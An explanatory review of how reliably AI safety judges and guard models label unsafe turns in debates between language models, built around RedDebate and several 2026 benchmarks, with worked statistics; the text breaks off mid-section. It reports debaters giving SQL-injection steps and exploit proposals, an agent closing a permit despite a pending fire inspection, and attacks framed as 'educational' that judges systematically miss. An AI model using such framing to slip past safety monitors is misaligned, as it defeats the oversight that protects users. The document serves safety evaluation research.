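# The reliability of independent AI judges in flagging unsafe content in debates between language models

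## What is an independent judge of a debate between models, and what does it do?

In research on debates between language models, an independent judge is a separate model that reads what the debating models wrote and labels each contribution safe or unsafe. Language models can generate dangerous text, such as working attack code or a false accusation ready to post under someone's name. To learn whether debating makes models safer, researchers have to count the dangerous contributions, and a single experiment can produce thousands. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a judge instead. The published safety figure for a debate then measures how often the judge labeled contributions unsafe.

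Few researchers have tested these judges on debates. Most of the evidence about them comes from single prompts, single responses, or ordinary conversations between a person and a model, and those results may not hold for debates.

### Debate as a method

In a multi-agent debate, several models receive the same prompt and each answers it alone. Each then reads the others' answers, criticises or borrows from them, and writes a new answer. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds. Each model is called a debater, what it writes in a round is a turn, and all the turns in order make up the transcript.

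Yilun Du and colleagues described the method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) as a way to get more accurate answers. On six tasks, including choosing good chess moves, their debates beat a single model that reasoned step by step or reflected on its own answer. Although the method was not designed for safety, safety researchers later used it to address harmful content, since a debater that has written something harmful may back down after seeing another debater refuse.

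The term "judge" was already in use in research on AI debate. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models on a zero-sum debate game in which a judge picks the winner. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate can help a weaker judge evaluate stronger models. Their judge has to work out which side is right. A safety judge instead gives a verdict on each turn, without comparing the debaters. If an argument contains a recipe for poison, it should get the same label whether it is argued well or badly.

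Models can also use debate to judge a response. *DialogGuard* (2026) offers four ways to score the risk in a model's response, and in one of them several models argue about the score. Those models assess a response from outside their debate, whereas a safety judge of debates examines the debate itself.

### RedDebate, step by step

The running example comes from *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025), a system that combines debate with red-teaming, which means deliberately provoking a model to find its weak spots. The International Conference on Machine Learning included *RedDebate* in its 2026 programme.

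The prompts meant to provoke unsafe content come from two public datasets. HarmBench's prompts ask for harmful things directly, and its text portion contains 400 of them, according to *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026). CoSafe's prompts are written as dialogues and approach the harm indirectly.

A debate starts with one prompt, which three debaters answer at the same time. The default debaters are Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini. Asad and colleagues chose these small open models because such models are more likely to misbehave. The answers go into a short-term memory that all three debaters can read. In the next round, each debater receives the prompt and everyone's earlier answers, then revises its own answer. Three rounds produce nine turns.

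The judge, which Asad and colleagues call the evaluator, comes in only after this. It labels each turn 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe, so N debaters arguing for T rounds yield N × T labels. With nine turns per debate, one debate on each of HarmBench's 400 prompts would yield 3,600 labels.

If any of the nine labels is 0, another model, the feedback generator, receives the labelled transcript and writes a short lesson about what went wrong. The lesson goes into a long-term memory that the debaters can use in later debates. (The feedback generator's instructions confusingly describe it as "a judge presiding over a debate", though it assigns no labels.) The labels therefore determine both the headline error rate, which is the share of turns that the judge flagged as unsafe, and which debates the system learns from. If the judge misses the only unsafe turn in a debate, the debaters look safer than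 they were and get no lesson from it.

The judge has to distinguish unsafe instructions from safe discussion of the same attack, as one sample debate shows. The prompt requests instructions for stealing password hashes from a database by SQL injection, which inserts commands through a website's input fields. In round one, one debater says its answer is for educational purposes and then gives the steps. Another refuses in a single sentence, and the third refuses at length and explains how to defend a database, with code. From round two on, all three discuss defence. Based on Asad and colleagues' description of this debate, the correct labels are one 0 (unsafe) and eight 1s (safe). But several of the safe turns use many of the same terms as the attack, and some contain SQL.

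A debater can also start by refusing and later give unsafe content. In a debate about planting a hidden way into a computer system, one debater briefly refused in round one, then proposed its own exploit in round two after reading two unsafe answers. The debaters' instructions tell them to avoid overly brief responses, which probably discourages short refusals. A judge that read only the opening answers would have passed this debater. In the SQL debate, the early instructions would have been missed by reading only the final answers.

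Some versions of RedDebate add helper agents, whose contributions the judge does not label. In one version, a "Socratic" agent asks the debaters a probing question between rounds, so the judge labels nine of the eleven contributions in a three-round transcript. In the "Devil–Angel" version, one debater faces a helper that always objects and another that always approves, and the judge labels three of the nine contributions. Asad and colleagues exclude the helpers because they guide the conversation and do not answer the prompt. This makes sense for measuring debaters, but it means a transcript can contain unsafe text even when every label is 1 (safe). Asad and colleagues describe the Devil's side as "possibly unsafe".

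The debaters criticise one another, but Asad and colleagues argue that they may be unable to correct each other when they share a flawed belief and all answer unsafely because of it. A separate judge supplies a signal from outside the group. Asad and colleagues also expect the debaters to help the judge, because several debaters writing different things are more likely to object to something subtle that the judge overlooks. In RedDebate, though, an objection cannot overturn a label, because only the judge assigns labels. The outside signal also helps only if the judge does not share the debaters' mistake, and a different model is less likely to share it but still could.

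### Guard models and prompted general models

There are two main kinds of judge. A guard model is trained specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe under a list of hazards. A general model is an ordinary chat model that receives written moderation instructions along with the text.

Meta set the pattern for guard models with Llama Guard in 2023. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta made the original by further training Llama-2-7B, a general model, and based the second version on Llama-3-8B. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes how the software puts a user's prompt, and optionally a model's response, into a template that lists 14 hazard categories, from violent crimes to abuse of a code interpreter. The model then generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the text violates. RedDebate uses a judge of this kind for its reported results,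 but Asad and colleagues cite the 2023 Llama Guard paper without naming a version.

Newer versions have replaced the original Llama Guard. Llama Guard 4, documented in NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) and accepts images as well as text. It is newer than Llama Guard 3, which *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) treats as the current generation. The 14 open guard models that Harsh and colleagues compared include Alibaba's Qwen Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian, Google's ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard. More arrived during 2026. *TRACE* (2026) lists YuFeng-XGuard, another Alibaba family, and describes it as "reasoning-centric". In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) built encoder-based classifiers, which read text without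 generating any, to avoid the running costs of large guard models.

Early guard models came with a default list of hazards, and many still do. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a safety policy that the developer supplies at the time of use. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* reports that gpt-oss-safeguard can classify a user's message, a model's reply or a whole chat. Its output has two parts, reasoning and a final answer, according to *CourtGuard* (2026).

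Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, turns the policy into a question. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that each request has an instruction (the context, how strict to be, optionally a definition of unsafe), one yes/no question such as whether the text promotes physical violence, and the text itself. The model writes no explanation. The software takes the raw scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

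score = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

If "yes" gets a raw score of 2 and "no" gets 0, the result is about 0.88. Someone still has to choose the score at which content is flagged.

In RedDebate, Asad and colleagues also tried the other kind of judge, GPT-4o-mini, a general model from OpenAI, with a one-page moderation prompt. They compared both judges with human labels on turns from HarmBench debates. The prompt requires a response to be helpful, polite and non-controversial, and to avoid explicit, abusive, harmful or racially insensitive content. It then supplies the debate question, one debater's response and any rules from the long-term memory, but not what the other debaters wrote. The model must answer "Yes" to block the response or "No" to allow it.

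| Judge | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | A prompt, optionally a response, and a list of hazards | "Safe", or "unsafe" with the violated categories |
| Qwen Guard | A prompt or a response | "Safe", "unsafe" or "controversial" |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A developer's written policy and a message, reply or chat | Reasoning, then a verdict |
| Shieldstral | An instruction, a yes/no question and the text | A score from 0 to 1 |
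| GPT-4o-mini as prompted in RedDebate | A moderation policy, the debate question, one turn and any memory rules | "Yes" (block) or "No" (allow) |

A general model can be a reasonable choice of judge even when a guard model is available. *BELLS-O* (2026) compares the two kinds as safety monitors, including the general models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and the guard models Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard. A general model can follow a new definition of "unsafe" as soon as someone writes it down. This used to be a clear advantage over guard models, but gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral have reduced it.

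Developers designed most guard models for exchanges between a person and a model, so the input is a prompt and sometimes a response to it. Debates don't fit this format well, because a turn from round two answers the original prompt and also replies to two other debaters. A researcher can enter the turn as the response, but the input then leaves out what the other debaters said.

### Measuring whether the judge is right

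Researchers normally check a judge against human labels, which are verdicts from people who read the same turns. Suppose people have labelled 100 turns and found 20 unsafe and 80 safe. A judge then labels the same turns.

| | Judge flags the turn | Judge passes the turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say unsafe | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| People say safe | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all turns on which the judge and the people agree, which here is (16 + 72) / 100 = 88%.

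Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct. The judge flagged 24 turns and 16 were unsafe, so precision is 67%.

Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe turns that the judge flags, which here is 16 of 20, or 80%. Most papers on guard models call this recall. Many also report an F1 score, which is 73% in this example. F1 is a kind of average of precision and sensitivity that drops sharply when either is low.

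The false-alarm rate is the share of truly safe turns that the judge flags, which is 8 of 80, or 10%. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong (8 of 24, or 33%).

Accuracy is the figure that misleads most easily. A judge that never flagged anything would score 80% on these turns while catching nothing at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. People call 20% of the turns unsafe and the judge flags 24%. If the two sets of labels had nothing to do with each other, both would say "unsafe" on 0.20 × 0.24 = 4.8% of turns and both would say "safe" on 0.80 × 0.76 = 60.8%. Chance agreement is therefore 65.6%, and

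kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) ≈ 0.65

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The judge that never flags anything gets exactly 0.

Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on how common unsafe turns are. If the same judge, with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, reviews 1,000 turns of which only 50 are unsafe, it catches 40 of the unsafe turns and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. Its precision falls from 67% to 30%, while its accuracy rises slightly to 89.5%. This matters when comparing debates on HarmBench with debates on CoSafe, because RedDebate's judge flags far fewer turns on CoSafe.

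Real judges trade these quantities against one another. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard for incoming prompts, describes a common problem in which a guard that relies on keywords catches many unsafe prompts but also blocks harmless ones that use similar words. The database-defence turns in the SQL debate would be a hard test for such a judge.

The comparison by Harsh and colleagues shows that sensitivity varies widely between models, although it covers only single prompts, not responses or debates. On 79,331 prompts, Qwen Guard had a sensitivity of 84%, with its "controversial" verdicts counted as unsafe, while the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard had 25%. Harsh and colleagues rank Qwen Guard first because they rank the models by sensitivity, on the grounds that missed harm is worse than a false alarm. They do not report false-alarm rates, but their precision figures imply rates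 of about 46% for Qwen Guard and 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard. (Their chart of the same results implies about 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard, which does not match their table.) A judge that flags nearly half of all safe text would be close to useless for counting unsafe turns, even if it works well as a filter.

Those false-alarm figures also need careful interpretation because the reference labels came from an automatic toxicity scorer, Perspective, rather than from people. Every safe prompt in the collection comes from a dataset that Perspective rated, and Harsh and colleagues counted any text scoring above 0.5 as unsafe. Some of Qwen Guard's apparent false alarms could be unsafe prompts that Perspective missed.

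### The same verdict and the right verdict

These measures all concern validity, or whether the judge's verdict is right. Consistency is a separate property. Self-consistency is how often one judge repeats its verdict when given the same text again, and inter-judge agreement is how often different judges give the same verdict on the same text.

The judge in the invented table could label the 100 turns a second time and produce the same labels as before. It would be perfectly self-consistent, but the same 12 verdicts would still be wrong. Researchers can get nearly identical labels on each run by switching off the randomness in how a model picks its words, as *CourtGuard* did for one of the guard models it tested. This makes the result easier to reproduce but no more accurate.

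Inconsistent verdicts show that a judge has made errors, even without human labels to check against. If a judge labels the same turn safe once and unsafe once, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. A judge that changes its verdict on 10 of 100 turns between two runs has therefore made at least 10 errors across both runs, an average of at least five per run. The actual number may be higher, because comparing the runs does not reveal errors that the judge repeats.

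Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right, and it may only reflect how they were trained. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* uses Llama Guard 3 as a "teacher" to train smaller classifiers. If one of these classifiers later agreed with Llama Guard 3 about a debate, that would mostly show that the training had worked. Agreement between two judges developed separately is better evidence, but they can still share a mistake.

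## How closely do judges match human labels?

The most direct evidence comes from Asad and colleagues, who compared both of RedDebate's judges with human labelers on real debate turns. Llama Guard agreed with the human labels on 87% of the turns and GPT-4o-mini on 81%. But most of the turns were probably safe, and Llama Guard seems to have caught only about six in ten of the unsafe ones.

### The human check in RedDebate

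Asad and colleagues labelled all 315 debater turns in a set of HarmBench debates as safe or unsafe, then compared each judge's labels with their own.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 87% | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 87% | 89% | 88% |

Llama Guard did better on every measure. Asad and colleagues conclude that either judge could replace human labelling, or at least do a first pass for people to review.

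The paper reports that people labelled the turns, but not how many took part, what definition of "unsafe" they used, or whether they could see the judges' verdicts while labelling. It also doesn't report how often two labellers gave the same turn the same label, which matters a great deal for interpreting the 87%.

### Rebuilding the counts

Asad and colleagues published percentages without the underlying counts, so the counts below are estimates worked out from the rounded percentages.

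Precision and recall both depend on which label counts as "positive". Call the number of positive turns P. A recall of 94% means that Llama Guard got 0.06P of them wrong. A precision of 90% means one wrong positive verdict for every nine correct ones, which adds 0.94P / 9, or about 0.104P, further errors. An accuracy of 87% means about 41 errors in 315 turns. So

0.06P + 0.104P ≈ 41, which gives P ≈ 249.

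The other class contains the remaining 66 turns. Llama Guard made about 26 of its 41 errors on these turns, so it labelled only about 40 of them (61%) correctly.

It matters a lot whether those 66 turns are safe or unsafe. In most papers on guard models, "positive" means unsafe, so recall is the same as sensitivity. Asad and colleagues don't define "positive", but here it almost certainly means safe, which would make the 66 turns the unsafe ones. RedDebate labels a safe turn 1, and software for computing these measures usually treats 1 as positive. The error rates also support this reading. If positive means safe, people found 21% of the turns unsafe and Llama Guard flagged about 17%. In the main HarmBench results without long-term memory, Llama Guard flagged between 21% and 39% of the default debaters' answers, depending on the method. If positive meant unsafe, Llama Guard would have flagged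 83% of the 315 turns, yet even the worst performer in those results, Mistral-7B answering alone, had an error rate of 58.5%.

With positive as safe, the counts for both judges come out like this:

| | Llama Guard passes | Llama Guard flags | GPT-4o-mini passes | GPT-4o-mini flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People say safe (249) | 234 | 15 | 222 | 27 |
| People say unsafe (66) | 26 | 40 | 33 | 33 |

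If "positive" means safe, as is likely, Llama Guard catches about 61% of unsafe turns and wrongly flags about 6% of safe ones, while GPT-4o-mini catches half of the unsafe turns and wrongly flags 11% of the safe ones. Judges that miss this many unsafe turns make debaters look safer than they are. If "positive" instead means unsafe, Llama Guard would catch 94% of unsafe turns but also flag 39% of safe ones, making it a decent filter but a poor way to count unsafe turns.

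On these labels, a judge that never flagged anything would score 79% for accuracy and 88% for F1, the same F1 as GPT-4o-mini. Because safe is the positive class, an F1 of 88% or 92% mostly reflects how common safe turns are.

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human labels after correcting for chance, is about 0.58 for Llama Guard and 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini. Agreement is well above chance for both judges but far from perfect.

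Asad and colleagues rounded their percentages, so several sets of counts fit their results. Based on the counts that fit Llama Guard's row, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 37% to 70%. If both judges were compared with the same human labels, as the description suggests, the counts must also fit GPT-4o-mini's row, which narrows the range to 53–69% and puts kappa between about 0.51 and 0.65. Researchers who know a judge's sensitivity can correct a published error rate for the unsafe turns the judge missed, but a range this wide would make the correction very rough.

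### 315 turns, perhaps 35 debates

The rounding range covers only the uncertainty about what happened on these turns, and the small sample adds more. If the 66 unsafe turns were independent, a 95% confidence interval around 61% would run from about 49% to 72%.

The 315 turns are probably not independent. A standard RedDebate debate has nine turns, so the 315 may come from 35 complete debates, and turns from the same debate tend to resemble one another. In the SQL debate, for example, a judge that mistook one turn about database defence for an attack would probably mistake several.

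Statisticians estimate the loss of information with a simple formula:

effective number of turns = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of turns, m is the number per debate, and r is the correlation between the judge's errors within a debate, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Nobody has published r for RedDebate. If it were 0.2, the 315 turns would carry about as much information as 121 independent ones, and the confidence interval would be wider.

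Asad and colleagues also don't break the errors down by round, so their overall figures don't show whether a judge did well on opening answers, which look like ordinary chatbot replies, but worse on later turns that discuss other debaters' answers.

### How often people agree with each other

Other human checks cover agents and chatbots instead of debates, but one of them measured human disagreement, which the RedDebate check did not. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In one scenario, an agent handles building permits. The records show that a fire-safety inspection is still pending, but a simulated user presses the agent to hurry, and it closes the permit on the third turn. GPT-5.4 then reads the full record of the interaction and labels it safe or unsafe.

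To check those labels, four students with backgrounds in AI worked in pairs on 160 four-turn records. The two students in each pair labelled the same records independently, using the same written guidelines and without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts.

The two students agreed with each other on 128 of the 160 records (80.0%). GPT-5.4 agreed with the students' individual labels nearly as often, in 250 of 320 comparisons (78.1%).

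A judge can match only one label when two people give opposite labels, as they did on 32 of the 160 records. Even a judge that matched both labels on the other 128 records would therefore score at most (2 × 128 + 32) / 320, or 90%. GPT-5.4's 78.1% is better understood relative to that maximum.

A rough calculation separates the judge's errors from the students'. Suppose each student mislabels a share e of the records, independently of the other. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so 2e(1 − e) = 0.20 and e is about 11%. If GPT-5.4's mistakes are also independent of theirs, its 78.1% agreement implies that it is right about 86% of the time. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because some records are harder than others, and two students who overlook the same violation will agree on a wrong label. In that case the students mislabel more than 11% of the records,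 and the estimate for GPT-5.4 is off as well.

The students may also have been rushed. Each spent two hours on the task, so if the pairs split the records evenly, they had about 90 seconds per record. More careful labelling might have produced fewer disagreements.

Jia and colleagues also report that GPT-5.4 matched 109 of the 128 labels that both students agreed on, or 85.2%. Agreed labels are more trustworthy, but this figure leaves out a fifth of the records, probably the hardest ones. Both figures are useful, because the 85.2% alone would make the judge look better than it is on borderline cases.

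RedDebate doesn't report how often human labelers agreed with each other, so Llama Guard's true sensitivity could be higher or lower than 61%. The unsafe group is small, so a few wrong human labels would change the sensitivity a lot. If people had wrongly marked ten safe turns as unsafe, only 4% of the safe turns, and Llama Guard had correctly passed all ten, its true sensitivity would be 40 out of 56, or 71%. People and Llama Guard may also both have passed some subtly unsafe turns, which would count as correct verdicts in the table. In that case, the true sensitivity would be below 61%. Having a second person label even 100 of the turns would have given some idea of how many labels were doubtful.

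### When labellers see the machine's answer

The students in that check couldn't be swayed by GPT-5.4's verdict because they never saw it. Other checks are less strict.

*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) collected conversations between people and the companion chatbot Replika from screenshots that users had posted on Reddit. One trained annotator labeled each of 2,123 conversations as one of eight kinds of harm or as "no harm". Twenty models did the same, and the label with the most votes was taken as their joint answer. Cohen's kappa between the models' joint answer and the annotator's label was 0.59.

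The 0.59 is almost the same as the rebuilt 0.58 for Llama Guard, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.59 describes the combined vote of 20 models, so it doesn't measure how well any single judge would do. It also covers nine categories, so if the annotator chose "physical aggression" and the models chose "verbal aggression", that counts as a disagreement even though both answers mean unsafe. There was only one annotator, so the 0.59 can't be compared with agreement between humans.

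The annotator then reviewed the labels while looking at the models' answers, and the revised labels became the answer key. Ren and colleagues scored each model against that key and found accuracies from 26% to about 86%. Revising labels this way can fix mistakes, but it also lets the models being tested influence the answer key, so the accuracies may be too high, particularly for models that usually agree with the majority.

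In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) report the highest agreement of these checks. They gave 16 models everyday tasks with text and photographs, in which a danger depends on something that happened earlier. For instance, a user might cut raw chicken on a board and later ask about slicing tomatoes on it. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each model handled the danger properly. In a manual audit of 300 randomly chosen conversations, its safety verdict matched the human one on 269 (89.7%).

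The audit included "case-by-case inspection of disagreements". Deng and colleagues don't report how many people did this or how often they agreed with each other. Inspecting only the disagreements can raise the judges' measured agreement with the human labels but can't lower it, because nobody rechecks the cases where they already agree.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a judge is right on 85% of conversations, a human auditor is initially right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 78%. The auditor then rechecks the other 22% and corrects all their own mistakes, which raises agreement to 86.5%, much closer to the judge's true accuracy. But if the auditor also accepts the judge's label in a third of the disagreements where the judge was wrong, perhaps because its written explanation sounds convincing, agreement rises to 91%, six points above the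 judge's accuracy. The published 89.7% could come from a judge that is right about 89% of the time and an auditor who corrects only their own mistakes, or from a less accurate judge and an auditor who defers to it more often.

A better procedure would have a second person recheck all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which verdict came from the judge.

### Which records people check

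The choice of records can change the result as much as the quality of the labelling. Ren and colleagues started with 43,851 conversation snippets, too many for one person to read, so they used models to select snippets for human review. Three models read every snippet, and three more read the 8,666 that at least two of the first three had flagged. People then reviewed 2,295 snippets, all of which at least four of the six models had flagged.

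No person read the 35,185 snippets dropped at the first step, so the benchmark leaves out any harm in them that the models missed. A judge's sensitivity on the remaining conversations will tend to look too high, because they contain only harm that other models could recognise.

False alarms, meanwhile, will tend to look too common, since the safe conversations in the benchmark are ones that had already fooled several models. In one of them, the user and Replika act out a horror scene with a kidnapping, and some models labelled it physical aggression. On the 465 safe conversations, false-alarm rates ran from 3% for a small Qwen model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3. On ordinary chats they would probably be lower. (The six screening models' own false-alarm rates add up to only about 2.7 flags per safe conversation, although the selection required at least four. The screening and the final scoring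 must have counted verdicts differently in some way.)

Debate researchers could make the same mistake by asking people to check only the turns that Llama Guard flagged. They would learn how many flags were wrong, but nothing about the unsafe turns it missed. Asad and colleagues avoided this by labelling every turn in the debates they chose, although they don't explain how they chose them.

Raw agreement is also hard to compare between studies because their mixes of safe and unsafe records differ. By its rebuilt rates, Llama Guard flags 61% of unsafe turns and 6% of safe turns. On RedDebate's sample, where 21% of turns are unsafe, those rates give 87% accuracy. If 47% were unsafe, the average rate Jia and colleagues report for their agents, accuracy would be about 78%, the same as GPT-5.4's agreement with individual students. If only 5% were unsafe, roughly the rate RedDebate reports for CoSafe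 using its judge, accuracy would be 92%.

Kappa allows a fairer comparison. Of the values below, only 0.59 was published. The two for RedDebate are calculated from the rebuilt counts. The other two are rougher because they assume that the audited records had the same mix of safe and unsafe as each study's overall results.

| Check | Records | Human labels | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
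| Asad and colleagues, Llama Guard | 315 debate turns | Number of labellers not reported | 87% | About 0.58 |
| Asad and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | The same 315 turns | The same labels | 81% | About 0.41 |
| Jia and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 160 agent records | Two students each, judge's verdict hidden | 78.1% | About 0.56 |
| Ren and colleagues, vote of 20 models | 2,123 companion chats | One annotator, before revision | Not reported | 0.59 (nine categories) |
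| Deng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 text-and-image conversations | Manual audit, disagreements inspected | 89.7% | About 0.79 |

Llama Guard's nine-point lead over GPT-5.4 in raw agreement almost disappears. On the same assumption, the two students in each pair would have a kappa of about 0.60 with each other, so GPT-5.4 is close to the human level on those records. Nobody has reported the human level on debates, so we don't know whether Llama Guard is close to it.

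The inspection of disagreements may not fully explain why Claude Opus 5.5 still stands out. For every conversation, it received a note describing the hidden danger, the evidence for it and what a safe answer would look like. In the chicken example, it didn't have to work out that the cutting board was the problem. RedDebate's judges had no such notes, and someone would have to write one for each debate on an arbitrary prompt. The 89.7% is therefore a poor guide to how a judge would do without that help.

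How well judges match human labels also depends on the kind of harm. Ren and colleagues found that models recognised open harm much better than hidden harm. Nineteen of the 20 models were right at least 80% of the time when they labelled a conversation as sexual behaviour, but none reached 80% for manipulation, which works by subtle pressure or deceit. The RedDebate check's largest gap is that all 315 turns came from debates on HarmBench's direct requests. On CoSafe's indirect prompts, RedDebate's judge, Llama Guard, flags only 4.5% to 8.1% of the turns and answers when the debaters have no long-term memory. Those low rates could mean that the debaters behave well on CoSafe or that Llama Guard misses much of the harm, and Asad and colleagues report no human labels for CoSafe debates that would show which.

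## Does a judge repeat its verdict, and do other judges agree?

A judge usually repeats its verdict when it reads the same text again, but different judges often disagree, especially when the harm is subtle. Most of the evidence comes from single responses, with a little from multi-turn conversations and almost none from debates. Several studies also tested judges that choose the better of two answers, which is a different task from labelling a turn safe or unsafe.

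### Running the same judge again

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its verdict can change between runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the model should always choose the most likely next word, and at 1.0, the default for the OpenAI models below, it sometimes chooses less likely ones.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how consistently verdicts repeat for GPT-4.1-mini and for GPT-4o-mini, which Asad and colleagues also tried as a judge in RedDebate. On each of 29 tasks, ranging from coding to ethics, each model compared the same two answers 50 times at temperature 1.0 and chose the better one or declared a tie. On average, about 86% of a judge's verdicts matched its most common verdict on that task.

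The 86% is the share of runs that match the judge's majority verdict, and two runs picked at random agree less often. If a judge chooses answer A in 43 of 50 runs (86%) and answer B in the other seven, two random runs agree only when both chose A or both chose B, which happens about 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time.

The average also combines two very different groups of tasks. On 14 of the 29 tasks, only 2.9% of verdicts differed from the majority. On the other 15, 23.6% did, and on one reasoning task GPT-4.1-mini reached 56%, which is possible only because it could also declare a tie. Applying the two-run formula to each group separately suggests that roughly one verdict in five would change on a rerun. Yagubyan's figure is one in seven, but that is the share of verdicts outside the majority.

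A safety judge may be more stable than this. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality (the judges' average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10), and recognising a working poison recipe should be easier than choosing between them. Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first, so some of the changes in verdict may come from the answer order, which wouldn't affect a judge that labels one turn at a time. Verdicts on borderline turns could still be as unstable as those on the harder tasks. On the ethics tasks, GPT-4o-mini never departed from its majority verdict, while GPT-4.1-mini did so 27% of the time.

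Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the share of verdicts outside the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's servers, where rounding and the grouping of requests can change a result slightly. On one task, however, GPT-4.1-mini still split its verdicts evenly. A judge that always preferred the first answer would do the same if the order kept changing, so server noise may not be the whole explanation.

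### Consistent and wrong

A judge can also repeat itself almost perfectly and still be a poor judge. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored the quality of 300 answers from GPT-2, a small and very old model, from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two models that run on an ordinary computer, then scored each answer three times.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
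|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score relative to people's | 23 points too high | 9.5 points too high |

LLaMA-3-8B was the more consistent judge but the less accurate one. On mathematics, its scores had a correlation of only 0.026 with human scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together.

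The human scores don't seem to be the problem, because the nine people agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967. Tiwari doesn't report the temperature, and a low temperature alone would produce repeated scores.

The two judges' scores correlated at 0.531 with each other, which is higher than either judge's correlation with people. The judges probably share some mistakes.

### What a majority vote can fix

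The usual remedy for unstable verdicts is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. This works well against random errors but doesn't help with systematic ones, which the judge makes nearly every time.

Suppose a set of debates contains 100 unsafe turns. On 70 of them the judge flags the turn with 80% probability on each run, so its misses are random. The other 30 hide an attack behind a disclaimer about educational purposes, like the opening turn in the SQL debate, and the judge flags each of these with only 10% probability. If p is the probability of a flag on one run, and the runs are independent, the probability that at least three of five runs flag the turn is

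10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

which is 94% for p = 0.8 and 0.9% for p = 0.1.

| Unsafe turns | Number | Caught by one run | Caught by a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attacks (p = 0.8) | 70 | 56 | 66 |
| Attacks behind a disclaimer (p = 0.1) | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 100 | 59 | 66 |

One run catches 59 turns, close to the 61% estimated for Llama Guard in RedDebate. Voting raises this to 66. With more runs the total would approach 70 but never pass it, because voting only yields the judge's most common verdict. That verdict is wrong on the 30 disguised attacks, so voting also loses the three that a single run catches by chance.

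False alarms follow the same pattern. If a judge has a 6% chance of flagging any given safe turn each time it runs, taking the majority of five verdicts lowers the false-alarm rate to about 0.2%. If it flags the same 6% of safe turns every time, perhaps because they contain SQL, the rate stays at 6%.

Yagubyan's results suggest how many runs a vote needs. One run matched the judge's 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, about three runs matched it 90% of the time, and 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. On the 15 unstable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 runs. The 50-run majority is only the verdict the judge gives most often. Nobody checked it against people's verdicts, although Yagubyan calls verdicts that differ from it "incorrect". In the example above, 50 runs would settle on the wrong label for all 30 disguised attacks.

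Voting also takes more computation, since five runs would raise the number of labels for a full set of HarmBench debates from 3,600 to 18,000. A researcher could first run the judge twice on a sample of turns to see whether voting would help. In the example, the two runs would disagree on about 28 of the 100 unsafe turns, so it would. If they hardly ever disagreed, the remaining errors would be systematic, and five runs would produce almost the same labels as one.

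### Different judges on the same text

A second judge can expose errors that repeated runs of the first judge would miss. How often the two judges disagree depends heavily on the kind of harm and the exact question.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had GPT-4o-mini answer 356 prompts. Three hundred asked for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or for decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The other 56 concerned more obvious harms, including violence, crime and self-harm. The researchers then used Google Translate to translate each prompt and answer into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

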